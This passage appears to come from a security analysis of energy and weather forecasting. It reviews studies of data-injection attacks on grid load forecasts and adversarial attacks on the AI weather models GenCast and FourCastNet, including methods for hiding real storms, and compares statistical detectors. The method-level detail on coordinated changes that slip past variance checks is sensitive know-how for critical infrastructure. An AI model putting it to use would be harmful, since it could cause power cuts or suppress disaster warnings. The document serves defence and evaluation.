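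For a grid operator, the kind of harm depends largely on the direction of the error. A load forecast that is too low can lead to power cuts, while one that is too high wastes money on unneeded power stations. Chen and colleagues' original study treated the grid as a single point. *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks* adds power lines and separate load forecasts for different places, using two standard test grids with 14 and 118 connection points.

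Both test grids had more than one and a half times the generating capacity needed for the year's highest load, so any shortage arose because the operator had scheduled too few stations. The operator kept a reserve of 3% of the forecast load, about twice the forecasting model's average error, and nobody lost power when the temperature forecasts were correct. But for a Swiss load of 8,000 MW, that reserve is 240 MW, less than half the shift in the load forecast that a 1 °F change to the temperature forecast could cause. Changes of up to 5 °F (2.8 °C) moved the load forecast by more than 1,200 MW in some hours.

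For each of 122 simulated days on the smaller grid, the researchers scheduled the power stations using the false forecasts and then tried to supply the real load. Some schedules failed because the running stations could not produce enough power, and others because the stations could not increase their output fast enough or because a line would have been overloaded. When the attacker could change temperatures by 5 °F and knew the layout of the grid, the operator had to cut off customers on more than 100 of the 122 days. Falsifying the forecast for one connection point was enough to force cuts on more than 40 days. An attacker who didn't know the layout and picked places at random could still cause cuts, but generally had to falsify more forecasts.

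The example on the larger grid covers a single day, with five and then ten falsified local forecasts. The operator switched off several generators it would otherwise have used, which led to overloaded lines and power cuts. This shows that such failures are possible, but one day is not enough to estimate how often they would happen.

The simulated operator can use only the generators it scheduled the day before. Real grid operators update their forecasts during the day, and many can start fast gas turbines or import power. They would probably avoid some of these power cuts by buying expensive electricity at short notice. Whether a low load forecast costs money or cuts off customers thus depends partly on how early the operator notices that the real load is higher.

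*Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Energy Storage Facility* (2022) estimates the financial cost using a model of the Texas power system. A 5% attack on the load forecast raised generation costs over a quarter by 17%, or about $20 million, and by 23% when wind supplied more than 40% of the power. These figures imply a cost of about $120 million without the attack, which is far too low for all the electricity generated in Texas in three months. The model therefore probably covers only part of the system or a scaled-down version of it, so the percentages are more informative than the dollar figure.

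### Restoring power after an outage

Small errors matter more after a blackout, when there is little spare power to correct them. Chao and colleagues simulated a local grid with 123 connection points, split into four islands. Each island reconnects its customers in stages, using solar plants, batteries and similar sources that feed the grid through inverters. Most of these inverters supply a fixed amount of power set by the plan. A few others, called grid-forming inverters, make up any difference between the planned and the real load. From the second stage onwards, the simulation limits how much they can change their output, because a sudden change could upset the grid's frequency.

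The attacker alters a few values in the past 72 hours of weather data, which distorts the load forecasts for seven connection points. Chao and colleagues made a restoration plan from the false forecasts and checked whether it could supply the real load. The table shows the smallest number of altered values that made each island's plan fail. The loads in the last column come from a run with eight altered values.

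| Island | Values altered | Stage that failed | Load left without power | Forecast and real load at that stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No failure found | – | 0% | – |
| 2 | 6 | Third | 22% | 3,004 and 3,013 kW |
| 3 | 8 | Third | 1% | 1,469 and 1,475 kW |
| 4 | 4 | Second | 81% | 2,822 and 2,844 kW |

In the fourth island, a forecast error of 22 kW, or 0.8% of the load, left most customers without power. The same island had withstood an error of 21 kW in the first stage, before the limit on changes in output applied. An operator can tell very little about the harm from the size of the error without also knowing how much the grid-forming inverters can still adjust.

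The false forecasts didn't change the order in which the operator closed switches and reconnected customers, but the restoration failed because the planned output no longer matched the load. A utility that checks only whether an attack changes its restoration sequence would miss this failure. With a false price, by contrast, an unchanged schedule means that the attack has cost nothing.

Chao and colleagues also ran the ordinary iterated sign method with 72 altered values. It caused failures of similar size in the second and fourth islands but none in the third, where eight well-chosen values had been enough to cause one. Their index of harm and ease of attack divides the share of load left without power by the number of altered values. The fourth island scores 0.81 ÷ 4, or about 0.20. An island that lost 20% of its load after one altered value would get almost the same score, so a utility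 that has to protect a hospital should look at the lost load and the number of altered values separately.

The simulation assumes that the forecasts would have been accurate without the attack. But even for the whole of Switzerland in normal conditions, Chen and colleagues' models were wrong by about 1.5% on average, and the load on a small island after a blackout is much harder to predict. A plan that fails because of a 0.8% error could easily fail without an attacker. A utility should therefore test its restoration plan against its usual forecast errors before it simulates an attack.

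## When the weather forecast itself is built on altered observations

If someone alters the readings a weather centre uses, the resulting forecast can mislead the hydrogen plant even if it arrives exactly as the centre calculated it. Comparing the received file with the supplier's original will not reveal the alteration. The amount of harm depends on what the centre does with the false readings before it forecasts.

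### From readings to a forecast

Weather centres collect readings from land stations, sea buoys, balloons, aircraft, ships and satellites. Satellites contribute nearly 90% of the data, according to Imgrund and colleagues. A polar-orbiting satellite scans the whole Earth about every 12 hours, while a geostationary satellite observes the same area almost continuously.

A forecasting model needs values at the points of a regular grid, but few instruments sit exactly on those points. Imgrund and colleagues worked with a grid of 65,160 points, one for each degree of latitude and longitude. With temperature, wind, humidity and other variables at several heights, it holds more than five million values. Data assimilation fills this grid. The centre begins with the *background*, a short-range forecast made from its previous estimate of the atmosphere, and adjusts it to fit the new readings. For a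 single temperature *x*, it looks for the value that makes this sum as small as possible:

(x − b)²/σ_b² + (x − o₁)²/σ₁² + (x − o₂)²/σ₂² + …

Here *b* is the background temperature, each *o* is a reading, and each *σ* is the error the centre expects from that source. A source with a smaller expected error gets more weight in the estimate. Real centres solve for the whole grid at once, so a reading also affects the estimates at nearby points.

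Suppose the centre expects an error of 1 °C in the background and 2 °C in each reading, but the background and all the unaltered readings are exactly right. The table shows how far false readings move the estimate.

| What someone falsifies | Error in the estimate |
|---|---|
| The only reading, by 4 °C | 0.8 °C |
| One of ten readings, by 4 °C | 0.3 °C |
| All ten readings, by 1 °C | 0.7 °C |

Centres also reject a reading if it doesn't fit earlier readings, its neighbours or the best estimate. These rules would probably remove a sudden jump like the one at Charles de Gaulle airport, but they give no grounds for removing ten readings that are each 1 °C too high, because each is within the expected error and the ten agree with one another.

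The background can then start to move towards the false readings. If the short-range forecast carries the 0.7 °C error forward unchanged and someone again raises all ten readings by 1 °C, the next estimate is 0.9 °C too high, and by then a correct reading would look too cold.

False readings have more influence when there are fewer sound ones, as the first two rows of the table show. Mother Jones' *Trump cuts to weather data may make forecasts less reliable, experts warn* (2026) describes reports that staff cuts have forced the US National Weather Service to scale back observations, including balloon launches. A spokesperson responded that the service still collects a wealth of data every day.

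Traditional models calculate future weather from the laws of physics. AI models learn from decades of past weather how one state of the atmosphere follows another, but the leading ones still start from an assimilated grid. That may change, because researchers at the European weather centre ECMWF are exploring forecasts made directly from raw readings, according to *The risk of weather data sabotage is rising*, an opinion article in MIT Technology Review by Kuglitsch, Dramsch and colleagues (2026). Such a system would not weigh each reading against a physical model and nearby stations.

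A network trained on raw readings would probably learn to give less weight to unreliable instruments, because that makes its forecasts more accurate. But it would learn this from ordinary faults, so a station with a good record would keep its full influence on the day someone tampered with it. A forecasting centre could still apply its rejection rules to the readings first, although small changes pass those rules.

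### How the attack on GenCast works

Imgrund and colleagues presented their attack on GenCast at a computer security conference in October 2025. They describe GenCast, a Google model, as the leading AI weather system. It takes two successive states of the atmosphere, 12 hours apart, and predicts the next one. It begins with random noise and refines it into a forecast over 40 steps, then uses that forecast as an input for predicting the following 12 hours. Each run begins with different noise, so several runs give a range of possible forecasts.

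The attacker first chooses a place and a quantity, such as the minimum forecast wind speed in the area around London. Raising this minimum makes the whole area look windy. The attacker then uses the model's gradient to find changes to the two input states that raise the chosen quantity as much as possible. For each variable, the changes must average zero over the grid and have a standard deviation of at most ε.

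GenCast's randomness makes this harder than attacking an ordinary network. Calculating a gradient through all 40 steps takes too much computing power, and a change that works with one sample of noise may fail with another. Imgrund and colleagues therefore replaced the 40 steps with two, one at a high noise level and one at a low level, and refined the changes over 50 rounds with fresh noise. When they used the simpler method from GenCast's training, the attack moved the rain forecast only a third as far.

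For the main test, they drew 100 sites at random from the world's 1,000 most populous urban centres and chose a random time in 2022 for each. They altered the data describing the atmosphere two days before that time and took the median of five GenCast runs. A false forecast counted as extreme if it departed from the seasonal average by more than a fixed threshold. To set the threshold, they took the largest departure in each year at each place, found the level exceeded in only 1% of years, and averaged it over the globe.

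| Quantity | Noise needed for a false extreme | Average increase at the 0.25% limit |
|---|---|---|
| Wind speed | About 0.08% | 30.7 m/s (111 km/h) over 12 hours |
| Temperature | About 0.08% | 24.6 °C |
| Rain | Under 0.05% | 221 mm in 12 hours |

Places far from the equator needed somewhat more noise, but still less than the limit. Two existing attacks on similar models did much worse. Only one reached any threshold within the limit, and only for temperature. Anyone who had tested GenCast with only those two methods would have thought it far more robust than it is.

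### How small the changes are

Imgrund and colleagues limit the size of the attacker's changes but not their number, so the attacker may alter every value on the globe. The percentages in the table are therefore easy to misread, as is the abstract, which refers to changing less than 0.1% of the measurements. The size limit is 0.25% of the standard deviation of the background error, meaning the usual difference between a short-range forecast and the state that the centre later assimilates.

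If the background error in a temperature is 1 °C, a typical change is therefore 0.0025 °C. The wording leaves some doubt, because the charts label the same percentage an increase in noise. If the attacker may raise the combined noise by 0.25%, a typical change could be about 0.07 °C, since independent errors combine through their squares:

√(1² + 0.07²) ≈ 1.0025

Either change is far smaller than the errors GenCast tolerates every day. The attack works because it coordinates changes to so many values. The two input states contain more than ten million values, so under the √*n* rule for linear models, coordinated changes would be about 3,000 times as effective as random changes of the same size. GenCast isn't linear, but the rule explains why a forecast can withstand large ordinary errors and still fail under tiny, deliberately chosen ones.

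The limit is based on what a single satellite might contribute. About 100 satellites supply ECMWF's data assimilation, so each averages about 1% of the total observation error. Because observation error is typically larger than background error, Imgrund and colleagues regard 1% of the background error as a cautious estimate of one satellite's influence. They allowed the attacker only a quarter of that.

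### Concealed storms and a missing heat wave

An attacker may prefer to hide a real event. Imgrund and colleagues tried this on three events, altering GenCast's inputs two and a half days before each peak. At that point, GenCast's unaltered forecast correctly predicted each event's location and extent.

Cyclone Amphan brought heavy rain and floods to Bangladesh, India and Sri Lanka in 2020. After the attack, the forecast showed no rain in the target region. It showed the storm dropping its rain over the sea and weakening before it reached land, which is a plausible course. A forecaster who checked the intermediate steps would have found no obvious break.

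For Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the attack lowered the forecast wind at the real landfall site near New Orleans and raised it at another point on the coast. The predicted storm track moved to the second point. The forecast air pressure shifted with the track, although the attack had targeted only the wind, so a check that wind and pressure agree might not have caught the false forecast.

The attack on the forecast of the 2006 European heat wave succeeded, but less convincingly. It targeted only the eastern part of the heat wave, but it also removed the heat from neighbouring areas of the forecast, which showed 5 to 10 °C around the North Sea. Any forecaster would have questioned those temperatures in summer. Imgrund and colleagues suggest that the attacker could aim for a chosen temperature instead of the lowest possible one.

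Three selected events can't show how often concealment succeeds. The 100 sites are better evidence about false extremes because they were chosen at random.

### A second attack, on FourCastNet

Arif and colleagues attacked another AI model, FourCastNet, in December 2025 with a method they call WAAPO, which controls where and how the inputs change. FourCastNet forecasts 20 weather variables on a quarter-degree grid. The attacker knows the whole model and tries to make its 24-hour forecast resemble the weather 120 hours ahead.

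The researchers first ran the attack without any limits on the changes. It moved the temperature forecast closer to the false target than to the real temperatures, but it changed all 20 variables, and they concede that a meteorologist could readily have noticed. They then allowed changes only to the air temperature two metres above the ground. WAAPO also penalises extreme values and abrupt differences between neighbouring points. The attack still moved the forecast about as far as before.

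In a further test, the researchers confined the changes to a rectangle over South America. The forecast there changed but didn't match the target. They suspect that FourCastNet mixes in information from surrounding areas, which dilutes a local change. The rectangle spans about 50 degrees of longitude and 75 of latitude, so someone who controls the instruments of a single country might have even less influence on the forecast.

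Arif and colleagues emphasise that their changes were smaller than random noise which FourCastNet withstands. That noise has a standard deviation of 0.3 in the model's standardised units. The temperature attack had 56.5% of the noise's overall size and the South American one 10.5%. But these figures compare totals over 20 variables and the whole globe, while the attacks alter one variable. For the values that the temperature attack actually changes, the typical alteration is

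0.565 × 0.3 × √20 ≈ 0.76

standard deviations, two and a half times the noise. The same calculation gives about 0.59 for the South American attack. Surface temperatures over the whole globe have a standard deviation of roughly 20 °C, so these alterations would be 10 °C or more. If that is right, a weather centre would hardly miss them. WAAPO is thus useful evidence that changing one variable can be enough, but poor evidence that the change could stay hidden. The published examples also seem to start from a single date in 2018.

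### Whether anyone could carry out the GenCast attack

The most serious doubt concerns the shortcut of altering the assimilated grid instead of the raw readings, because a fine pattern of raised and lowered values in the readings could easily blur before it reached the grid. A weather satellite mostly measures radiation, which the forecasting centre has to convert into temperature and humidity. Assimilation then spreads each reading over neighbouring grid points and balances it against readings from other instruments.

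Imgrund and colleagues reply that their noise limit is conservative and that AI will soon perform the assimilation too. This leaves open whether the pattern would survive assimilation today. Finding out would require altering one satellite's readings in a test copy of a forecasting centre's assimilation system and checking how much of the pattern remains.

The attack also requires access to the full model. If developers stopped publishing their models, an attacker would have to experiment on the live system, where 1,000 queries would take an estimated 500 days or so. Imgrund and colleagues mention two possible ways to avoid this but don't report testing either. A single pattern might mislead the model on many different days, or the attacker could train a substitute on the centre's published forecasts. Training a substitute would be slow because the attacker can't choose the inputs.

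An attacker might get a substitute model sooner by using a published one, or by training a similar one on the public weather archive that GenCast learned from. Whether changes calculated for one weather model mislead another is therefore an important open question, and it can't be settled from this study, which tests only GenCast.

The attacker also has to keep altering observations while the centre updates its forecasts, but Imgrund and colleagues add that this persistence might help the attacker. Each assimilated state passes part of its error to the next, as in the example with ten readings, so the attacker could spread smaller changes over a longer time.

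The need to sustain the attack is a real obstacle when the target is a hurricane warning, because officials watch every update until the storm arrives. But the hydrogen plant commits once a day, at noon, so a forecast corrected that evening comes too late for the auction. A forecast based on midnight readings must look 42 hours ahead to cover 6 p.m. on the day after the auction, which is close to the two-day lead in the experiments.

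### Whether weather centres should wait

Imgrund and colleagues argue that centres should delay large-scale use of AI weather models unless they can fully trust their data sources. In their simulation, a statistical test seldom detected the attack, even under ideal conditions. Requiring full trust, taken literally, could delay large-scale use forever, because many governments operate the satellites. Imgrund and colleagues also acknowledge that a determined attacker could compromise a trusted source without anyone noticing.

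Centres did not wait. The US weather agency NOAA launched a group of AI global forecasting models in late 2025, as Mother Jones reports.

Kuglitsch and colleagues consider the risk relatively manageable for now. They think monitoring by people or existing statistical methods can usually catch tampering with a single station. They worry more about someone who remotely changes many stations at once, each by a plausible amount. Existing controls are poor at detecting this, and careful checks take hours or days, while forecasts have to go out on schedule. They describe possible attackers ranging from a lone speculator, to traders who bias renewable energy forecasts to move electricity prices, to a state that triggers or suppresses a disaster warning.

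Their article offers expert judgement and no measurements. Dramsch works on ECMWF's AI model, so knows first-hand how a centre handles its data, but also has a professional interest in AI forecasting.

The two groups agree that small, coordinated changes can pass today's checks, but disagree mainly about how close anyone is to making them. Imgrund and colleagues think access to one satellite is enough, but they haven't shown that altered readings from it survive assimilation. As long as centres keep assimilation, the calmer view seems better supported. The case for delay is stronger for systems that forecast straight from raw readings, because they would remove the assimilation step, an obstacle the GenCast study had to bypass.

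One disputed question is whether comparing AI forecasts with those of physics-based models would expose the tampering. Imgrund and colleagues say that checking only the extremes the AI predicts would miss an attack that hides a storm. They add that when the two forecasts conflict, the AI may be right, because GenCast has predicted extremes earlier and more accurately than physics-based models. A forecasting centre can avoid the first problem by comparing every forecast.

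Carbon Brief's *Traditional models still outperform AI for extreme weather forecasts* describes a study in which ECMWF's physics-based model did better than three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, on the extremes of 2020. Mother Jones mentions an April 2026 study with a similar result and explains that AI models have trouble with records because they tend to predict weather like that of the past. The study Carbon Brief describes did not test GenCast, another AI model, which may still be better at extremes than those three. But a forecasting centre shouldn't assume that the AI is right whenever it disagrees with the physics-based model about a record storm.

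A physics-based model that starts from the same altered readings is not necessarily safe either. Imgrund and colleagues don't report running their altered states through one. Doing so would also show how much of the damage comes from the weather's sensitivity to small changes and how much from GenCast.

### From a false wind forecast to the plant's schedule

An attacker can mislead the hydrogen plant with a modest change to the wind forecast in the right hours. A false hurricane would not help, because turbines shut down in very strong wind and everyone would look at the weather map.

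Suppose (the figures are invented) that the wind at turbine height across Germany will be 7 m/s at 6 p.m. tomorrow, which gives 10 GW of onshore wind power. Altered observations raise the forecast to 8 m/s. That is a thirtieth of the average increase that Imgrund and colleagues produced at their limit, although they aimed at single places and this attacker needs a whole region. At moderate speeds, a turbine's output rises roughly with the cube of the wind speed, so the weather firm that converts wind into power predicts

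10 × (8 ÷ 7)³ ≈ 15 GW

The real price at 6 p.m. will be €120 per MWh. If the plant's price model has learned that each extra gigawatt of wind lowers the price by €3, it now predicts €105. For 3 p.m., when the wind forecast is correct, it predicts the real price of €110. The evening looks cheaper, so the optimiser moves 25 MWh of consumption from 3 p.m. to 6 p.m., and the plant pays €250 more than it needed to.

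Lower prices all day might leave the schedule unchanged, so the attacker has to change when the forecast shows the wind arriving, for example by moving a front from midnight to late afternoon. In the Katrina experiment, Imgrund and colleagues changed the storm's forecast path, but they do not report trying to control its arrival time to the hour.

Other forecasts may dilute the change before it reaches the plant. If the plant uses the average of four wind forecasts and only one relies on the attacked model, the average rises from 10 to 11.25 GW. The predicted evening price falls to about €116, and the plant stays with 3 p.m. The four forecasts may all use the same satellites. Averaging them still helps if a pattern calculated for one model does not affect the others, but again, nobody has tested this.

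The result is different if the false forecast reaches the whole market. The day-ahead auction takes place before the wind blows, so its prices depend on how much wind the traders expect. If they all expect 15 GW, the real price at 6 p.m. falls to about €105. The plant's forecast is then correct, and it saves €125 by moving its consumption. Companies that sold 5 GW of wind power they can't deliver bear the loss, because they have to replace it at short notice. Kuglitsch and colleagues expect this kind of manipulation from traders. The plant loses money when its wind forecast depends more heavily on the attacked model than the forecasts of other buyers and sellers do.

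## Detecting small and plausible changes

If someone raises the evening wind forecast from 24 to 30 GW, the hydrogen plant receives an ordinary figure for a windy day. The plant can detect the change only by comparing the figure with something else, such as an earlier version of the forecast, a second supplier's figure or the wind output measured the next day. Simple comparisons catch faults and crude tampering, but to detect a change no larger than the usual forecast error, an operator needs a good second source or weeks of data.

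### Checks on the feed alone

The simplest check rejects impossible values, such as more wind power than the country's turbines can produce. It takes a few lines of code and will catch switched units, corrupted files and careless attacks. Separate limits for each month and hour are tighter, but they still have to allow for record weather, so a false value of 30 GW passes.

A limit on the rate of change compares each value with the one before, and would have flagged the evening jumps at the Paris airport. The same comparison can also detect too little change. In *A load-based temperature prediction model for anomaly detection*, a thesis on temperature data for load forecasting, Sobhani (2017) found periods in New England's records when the temperature stayed exactly the same for hours, probably because of a reporting error or a poor method of filling gaps. But if someone adds 1 °C to every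 hourly reading of the day, the differences between hours stay the same, so the check does not detect the change.

An operator that stores every version of a forecast can also check the revisions. If the 6 a.m. version predicted 24 GW for the evening and the 9 a.m. version predicts 30 GW, the operator can compare this with past revisions to see how unusual a 6 GW change in three hours is. This can expose an attacker who starts altering the forecast between two versions, but not one who altered the first version too.

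### Checks against related data

Related variables should be consistent with each other. In the earlier wind example, a wind speed of 7 m/s gave 10 GW, so a 15 GW power forecast that arrives with a 7 m/s wind forecast is suspicious. This check takes more work because someone has to model the relationship between the variables. It works if the attacker changed only the power forecast. If the attacker altered the observations behind the wind forecast, raising it to 8 m/s and the resulting power forecast to 15 GW, both forecasts are wrong but consistent, and the check misses the change.

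A utility has a better comparison, because its own meters record how customers respond to the weather. Sobhani reversed the usual load forecasting model to predict temperature from load, hour, month and weekday. Since both heating and air conditioning raise the load, he fitted separate equations for cold and warm conditions. He also used the load in the three hours before and after each reading. The predictions differed from the recorded temperature by about 1.3 °C on average. The method flags a reading if it differs from the prediction by more than the average error plus one standard deviation.

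To test the method, Sobhani altered randomly chosen hours in two years of temperature data. He multiplied the Fahrenheit readings, so the table shows the effect of each change on a reading of 60 °F (15.6 °C).

| Increase | Change at 60 °F | Missed when 10% of hours were false | Missed when 40% of hours were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.7 °C | 80% | 83% |
| 10% | 3.3 °C | 41% | 57% |
| 20% | 6.7 °C | 14% | 36% |
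| 40% | 13.3 °C | 4% | 28% |

The method missed most of the small changes, although it flagged up to 6% of the unaltered hours, which can mean more than one false alarm a day. It missed more when more of the data was false, because the false readings raised the average error, which raised the threshold for flagging an hour. An operator can avoid this by setting the threshold using data from a period they trust.

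On the real New England data, removing the flagged readings improved the load forecast for only 32 of 56 combinations of load zone and weather station. Sobhani considers that data already fairly clean. Sobhani, Hong and Martin (2020) also use local load to check temperatures in *Temperature anomaly detection for electric load forecasting*. They warn that quality-controlled data from commercial vendors may still have many defects, though many forecasters use it "in full faith".

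The method can only check past temperatures, since nobody knows tomorrow's load yet. It therefore suits the archive a utility uses for retraining. An attacker would have to falsify the load records as well to poison that archive unnoticed.

The operator can also compare a station with its neighbours, but has to obtain their data and learn how much the stations normally differ. The comparison reveals a single heated thermometer, but it can also raise a false alarm during a real local storm. It fails if someone tampers with all the stations, as the Colorado farmers tried to do with the rain gauges.

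### A 1 °C shift in a temperature forecast

An operator can test a feed for small errors by comparing it with a second supplier's forecast and with later measurements. Suppose a utility subtracts the measured temperature from the forecast each day, and the differences are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1.5 °C. The utility worries only about forecasts that are too warm, because they would make it underestimate the heating load. It accepts a false alarm on 1% of ordinary days, so it sets the threshold at 3.5 °C, which is 2.33 standard deviations above zero.

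If someone adds 1 °C to the forecast, the ordinary error still has to contribute another 2.5 °C to set off the alarm. That happens on about 5% of days.

Averaging helps because ordinary errors partly cancel while the shift remains. The average of *n* residuals has a standard deviation of 1.5/√*n*. For an 80% chance of detecting the shift, it has to lie another 0.84 standard deviations above the threshold, so the utility needs

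n = ((2.33 + 0.84) × 1.5 ÷ 1)² ≈ 23 days

Now suppose the utility buys a second forecast, and the two usually differ by much less, with a standard deviation of 0.8 °C.

| | Later measurement | Second forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the residual | 1.5 °C | 0.8 °C |
| Threshold for a daily alarm | 3.5 °C | 1.9 °C |
| Chance of catching a 1 °C shift on a given day | 5% | 14% |
| Days needed for an 80% chance, using the average | 23 | 7 |

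The second forecast also arrives before the utility has to plan. If each forecast has an error of 1.5 °C and the errors are independent, the two differ by 2.1 °C, so the second forecast is a worse check than the measurement. The difference falls to 0.8 °C if the errors have a correlation of about 0.86, but a correlation that high may mean the forecasts share an upstream source. If someone falsifies that source by adding 1 °C, both forecasts rise equally and the difference doesn't change.

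The later measurement still shows the error in that case, unless someone has also tampered with the thermometer. Both tests are therefore worth running, even though the measurement is slower.

Even smaller shifts, of 1 °F (0.56 °C), distorted the load forecast in Chen and colleagues' study. With a standard deviation of 1.5 °C, the daily test would detect a shift of that size only 2.5% of the time, and the test on the average would need 73 days to detect it.

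Unlike those in the example, real errors can be correlated from one day to the next. If a warm spell makes forecasts too cool for several days, averaging the residuals removes less of the error. With a correlation of 0.5, the 23-day test would have a false-alarm rate of about 8% instead of 1%. A utility that corrected the threshold to restore the 1% rate would need about 67 days to detect the shift. The errors may also not be normally distributed. *Probabilistic Forecast Combination for Anomaly Detection in Building Heat Load Time Series* (2021) rejects the normal distribution as too simple for reliable anomaly detection in single buildings, where a few users' behaviour strongly affects the load. An operator can instead set the threshold from its own past residuals, but needs several hundred of them to estimate a 1% rate reasonably well.

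### Cumulative tests and the attacker who waits

A utility doesn't know when an attack starts, so it can't choose the right 23 days in advance. A cumulative sum solves this by updating a running total *S* after each residual *r*:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + rₜ − 0.5)

The total grows when the forecast is more than 0.5 °C too warm, half the shift the utility wants to detect. It never falls below zero, so a long quiet period can't offset a later attack. If the alarm is triggered when the total reaches 5.6 °C, the test gives a false alarm about once every 100 days on average, the same as the daily test. It detects a lasting 1 °C shift after about 10 days on average, compared with 21 for the daily test.

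An attacker can defeat the averaging by acting only on chosen days. If they add 1 °C on one day in five, the average shift falls to 0.2 °C and the number of days needed to detect it rises 25-fold, to about 565. The cumulative sum also falls between attacks.

The operator can recover some of this by working out which days an attacker would choose. For the hydrogen plant, these might be days when two groups of hours have almost the same forecast price, or when the gap between them is large enough to make a swap expensive. If the attacker acts on the same fifth of days that the operator tests separately, collecting 23 such days takes about four months. That is still slow, and the attacker may choose days by a different rule.

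An attacker can also make changes that cancel out over a day. If the attacker lowers the wind forecast for the night and raises it by the same amount for the evening, the daily average stays the same but the plant buys electricity at the wrong time. A test on the evening residual minus the night residual would find this pattern. Each plant should test the average error and also the combinations of errors that would change its schedule.

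### What false alarms cost

A 1% false-alarm rate sounds low, but an operator that tests 50 feeds once a day will get

50 × 365 × 0.01 ≈ 180 false alarms a year

Testing every hourly value separately would produce about 4,400 alarms. The alarms also tend to cluster, because one unexpected storm can trigger them on many feeds at once. An attacker might choose such a day, when staff can attribute every alarm to the storm.

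If someone adds 1 °C to one of the 50 feeds for a month, the daily test raises one or two genuine alarms at the 5% detection rate from the example. These are less than 1% of the year's alarms. At half an hour per alarm, staff would spend about 90 hours checking the year's alarms and might still not recognise the attack.

Raising the threshold leaves fewer alarms to investigate but makes the test less sensitive. To get only one false alarm a month from all 50 feeds, the operator must set the threshold at about 4.8 °C. The test then catches the 1 °C shift on only 0.5% of days, or 2.5% if the operator uses the second forecast and sets that threshold the same way. Operators with limited staff will probably do better by testing fewer feeds well, starting with those that affect the most costly decisions.

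### The variance test on the GenCast attack

Weather centres have far more data to test, but Imgrund and colleagues found that this did not help them much against their attack on GenCast. They modelled the attack as extra noise added to the natural error in the assimilated data:

total variance = σ² + ε²

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of the natural error and *ε* is that of the attacker's changes. A chi-square test checks whether the measured variance is higher than chance would explain. Imgrund and colleagues assumed that the natural variance never changes and that the centre knows it exactly. They also counted only the background error as natural noise, which makes an attack easier to detect. For each attack, they used the smallest changes that produced a false extreme in the forecast. The table shows the chance of detecting their attack and the two existing methods they compared it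 with, AdvDM and DP-Attacker.

| Attack | Wind speed | Temperature | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDM | Over 99.99% | 99.92% | Over 99.99% |
| DP-Attacker | 95.04% | 45.85% | 95.33% |
| Imgrund and colleagues' attack | 3.07% | 2.96% | 0.20% |

The older attacks need much larger changes to produce an extreme, and the extra noise usually makes them detectable. A real centre would do worse at detection than the table suggests, because natural errors vary with the weather and nobody knows their variance exactly. An error of even 1% in the centre's estimate of the normal noise is larger than the whole attack.

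Imgrund and colleagues' conclusion that statistical detection is not a viable defence is broader than their result supports, partly because the detection rates depend on how many false alarms the centre accepts. A variance test flags data with added noise at least as often as clean data, so a detection rate of 0.2% implies a false-alarm rate of 0.2% or less. A centre that runs a single test on each of two forecasts a day could accept a false-alarm rate of 1%, or about seven false alarms a year, and would catch somewhat more attacks.

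More importantly, the variance test measures the amount of noise but not its pattern, and the attack depends on the pattern. For example, a linear model might have 10,000 inputs, each with an independent natural error of standard deviation 1. An attacker could raise or lower each input by 0.05, whichever increases the forecast. This raises the variance by 0.25%, but chance alone changes the measured variance by about 1.4%, so the test can barely detect the attack.

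Now suppose the defender knows, for each input, which sign of error would push the forecast up. He multiplies each error by that sign and adds the results. The attack adds 10,000 × 0.05 = 500 to this sum. Natural errors give the sum a standard deviation of √10,000 = 100, so the attack shifts it by five standard deviations.

A real defender doesn't know which place or quantity the attacker has chosen, but can use the forecasting model to calculate a pattern for each likely target. If the defender tests 10,000 patterns and accepts a 1% chance of even one false alarm, the threshold has to rise to about 4.75 standard deviations, which would still catch this attack about 60% of the time.

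The example is much simpler than GenCast. Real errors are correlated, and some may resemble the patterns the model responds to most strongly. An attacker who knew about the test could also choose a less effective pattern that avoids it. But the calculation shows that a test for the pattern can detect an attack that a test of the total noise misses, and Imgrund and colleagues tested only the total noise.

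Three general-purpose anomaly detectors were less successful against *FABLE* (2025), another attack on AI weather models, than against the other attacks in the same study. The most sophisticated detector, isolation forest, worked better than the other two. It separates unusual cases by repeated random splits. None of the three uses the weather model itself to look for harmful patterns, so that approach is untested here too.

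### Detectors for attacks on energy forecasts

Some recent detectors use the forecasting model. In *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check*, Ma, Sun and colleagues (2025) use the fact that time-series foundation models accept inputs of different lengths. In one test, they split 480 hourly values into two series, one of odd-numbered hours and one of even-numbered hours. The model made a forecast from each, and the detector measured the correlation between the two forecasts. Normal data should give similar forecasts, but an attacker tunes the changes to the full series, so their effect should differ between the halves.

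The detector sets its threshold from clean data alone. In this test, it flagged one of 66 normal series and missed two of 66 falsified ones. Across three forecasting models and three energy datasets, it missed between 0% and 8.7% of attacks. It flagged up to 7.2% of normal series, although the researchers had aimed for about 1%. In some cases they had fewer than 70 clean series, too few to set a 1% threshold precisely. At 3.9%, the false-alarm rate in several tests, checking 50 feeds daily would produce about 710 false alarms a year.

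A detector also has to withstand an attacker who knows about it. Ma and colleagues argue that theirs does, because the defender can choose at random how to shorten the series. They tested this with an attack that altered only 40% of the values, and the detector missed 1% of those attacks, but the attack wasn't designed to deceive it. An informed attacker would look for changes that push the forecasts from the shortened series in the same direction. Raising the whole load history by a few per cent might do this without any special method, because both forecasts would rise and still correlate. The published tests don't rule this out.

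Ma and colleagues also updated the threshold by adding each accepted series to the reference data, which reduced the number of missed attacks in their tests. In practice, an attacker could exploit these updates to shift the threshold gradually, because every falsified series that passes becomes part of what the detector treats as normal.

*Detect, Repair and Audit* describes a more elaborate detector, in which six small models use features such as the time of day, the shape of the forecast and how well the forecasting model predicts the latest known values. A seventh model combines their outputs. The study reports F1 scores, which combine the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The best version scored at least 0.92 on three load datasets with two kinds of attack, while the anomaly detector supplied with the commercial model TimeGPT never exceeded 0.32.

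The comparison overstates the new detector's advantage. Half of the test data was falsified, so a program that flagged everything would score 0.67. TimeGPT's detector flags individual values outside their expected range, which is a different task, and its low score makes it a weak baseline. Some other versions of the new detector scored only about 0.78.

Real attacks also make up far fewer than half of all cases. In a comparison of ways to combine the six verdicts, the best method caught 96.2% of attacks and flagged 2.2% of normal data. If one series in 1,000 were falsified, only about one in 24 of that method's alarms would be genuine.

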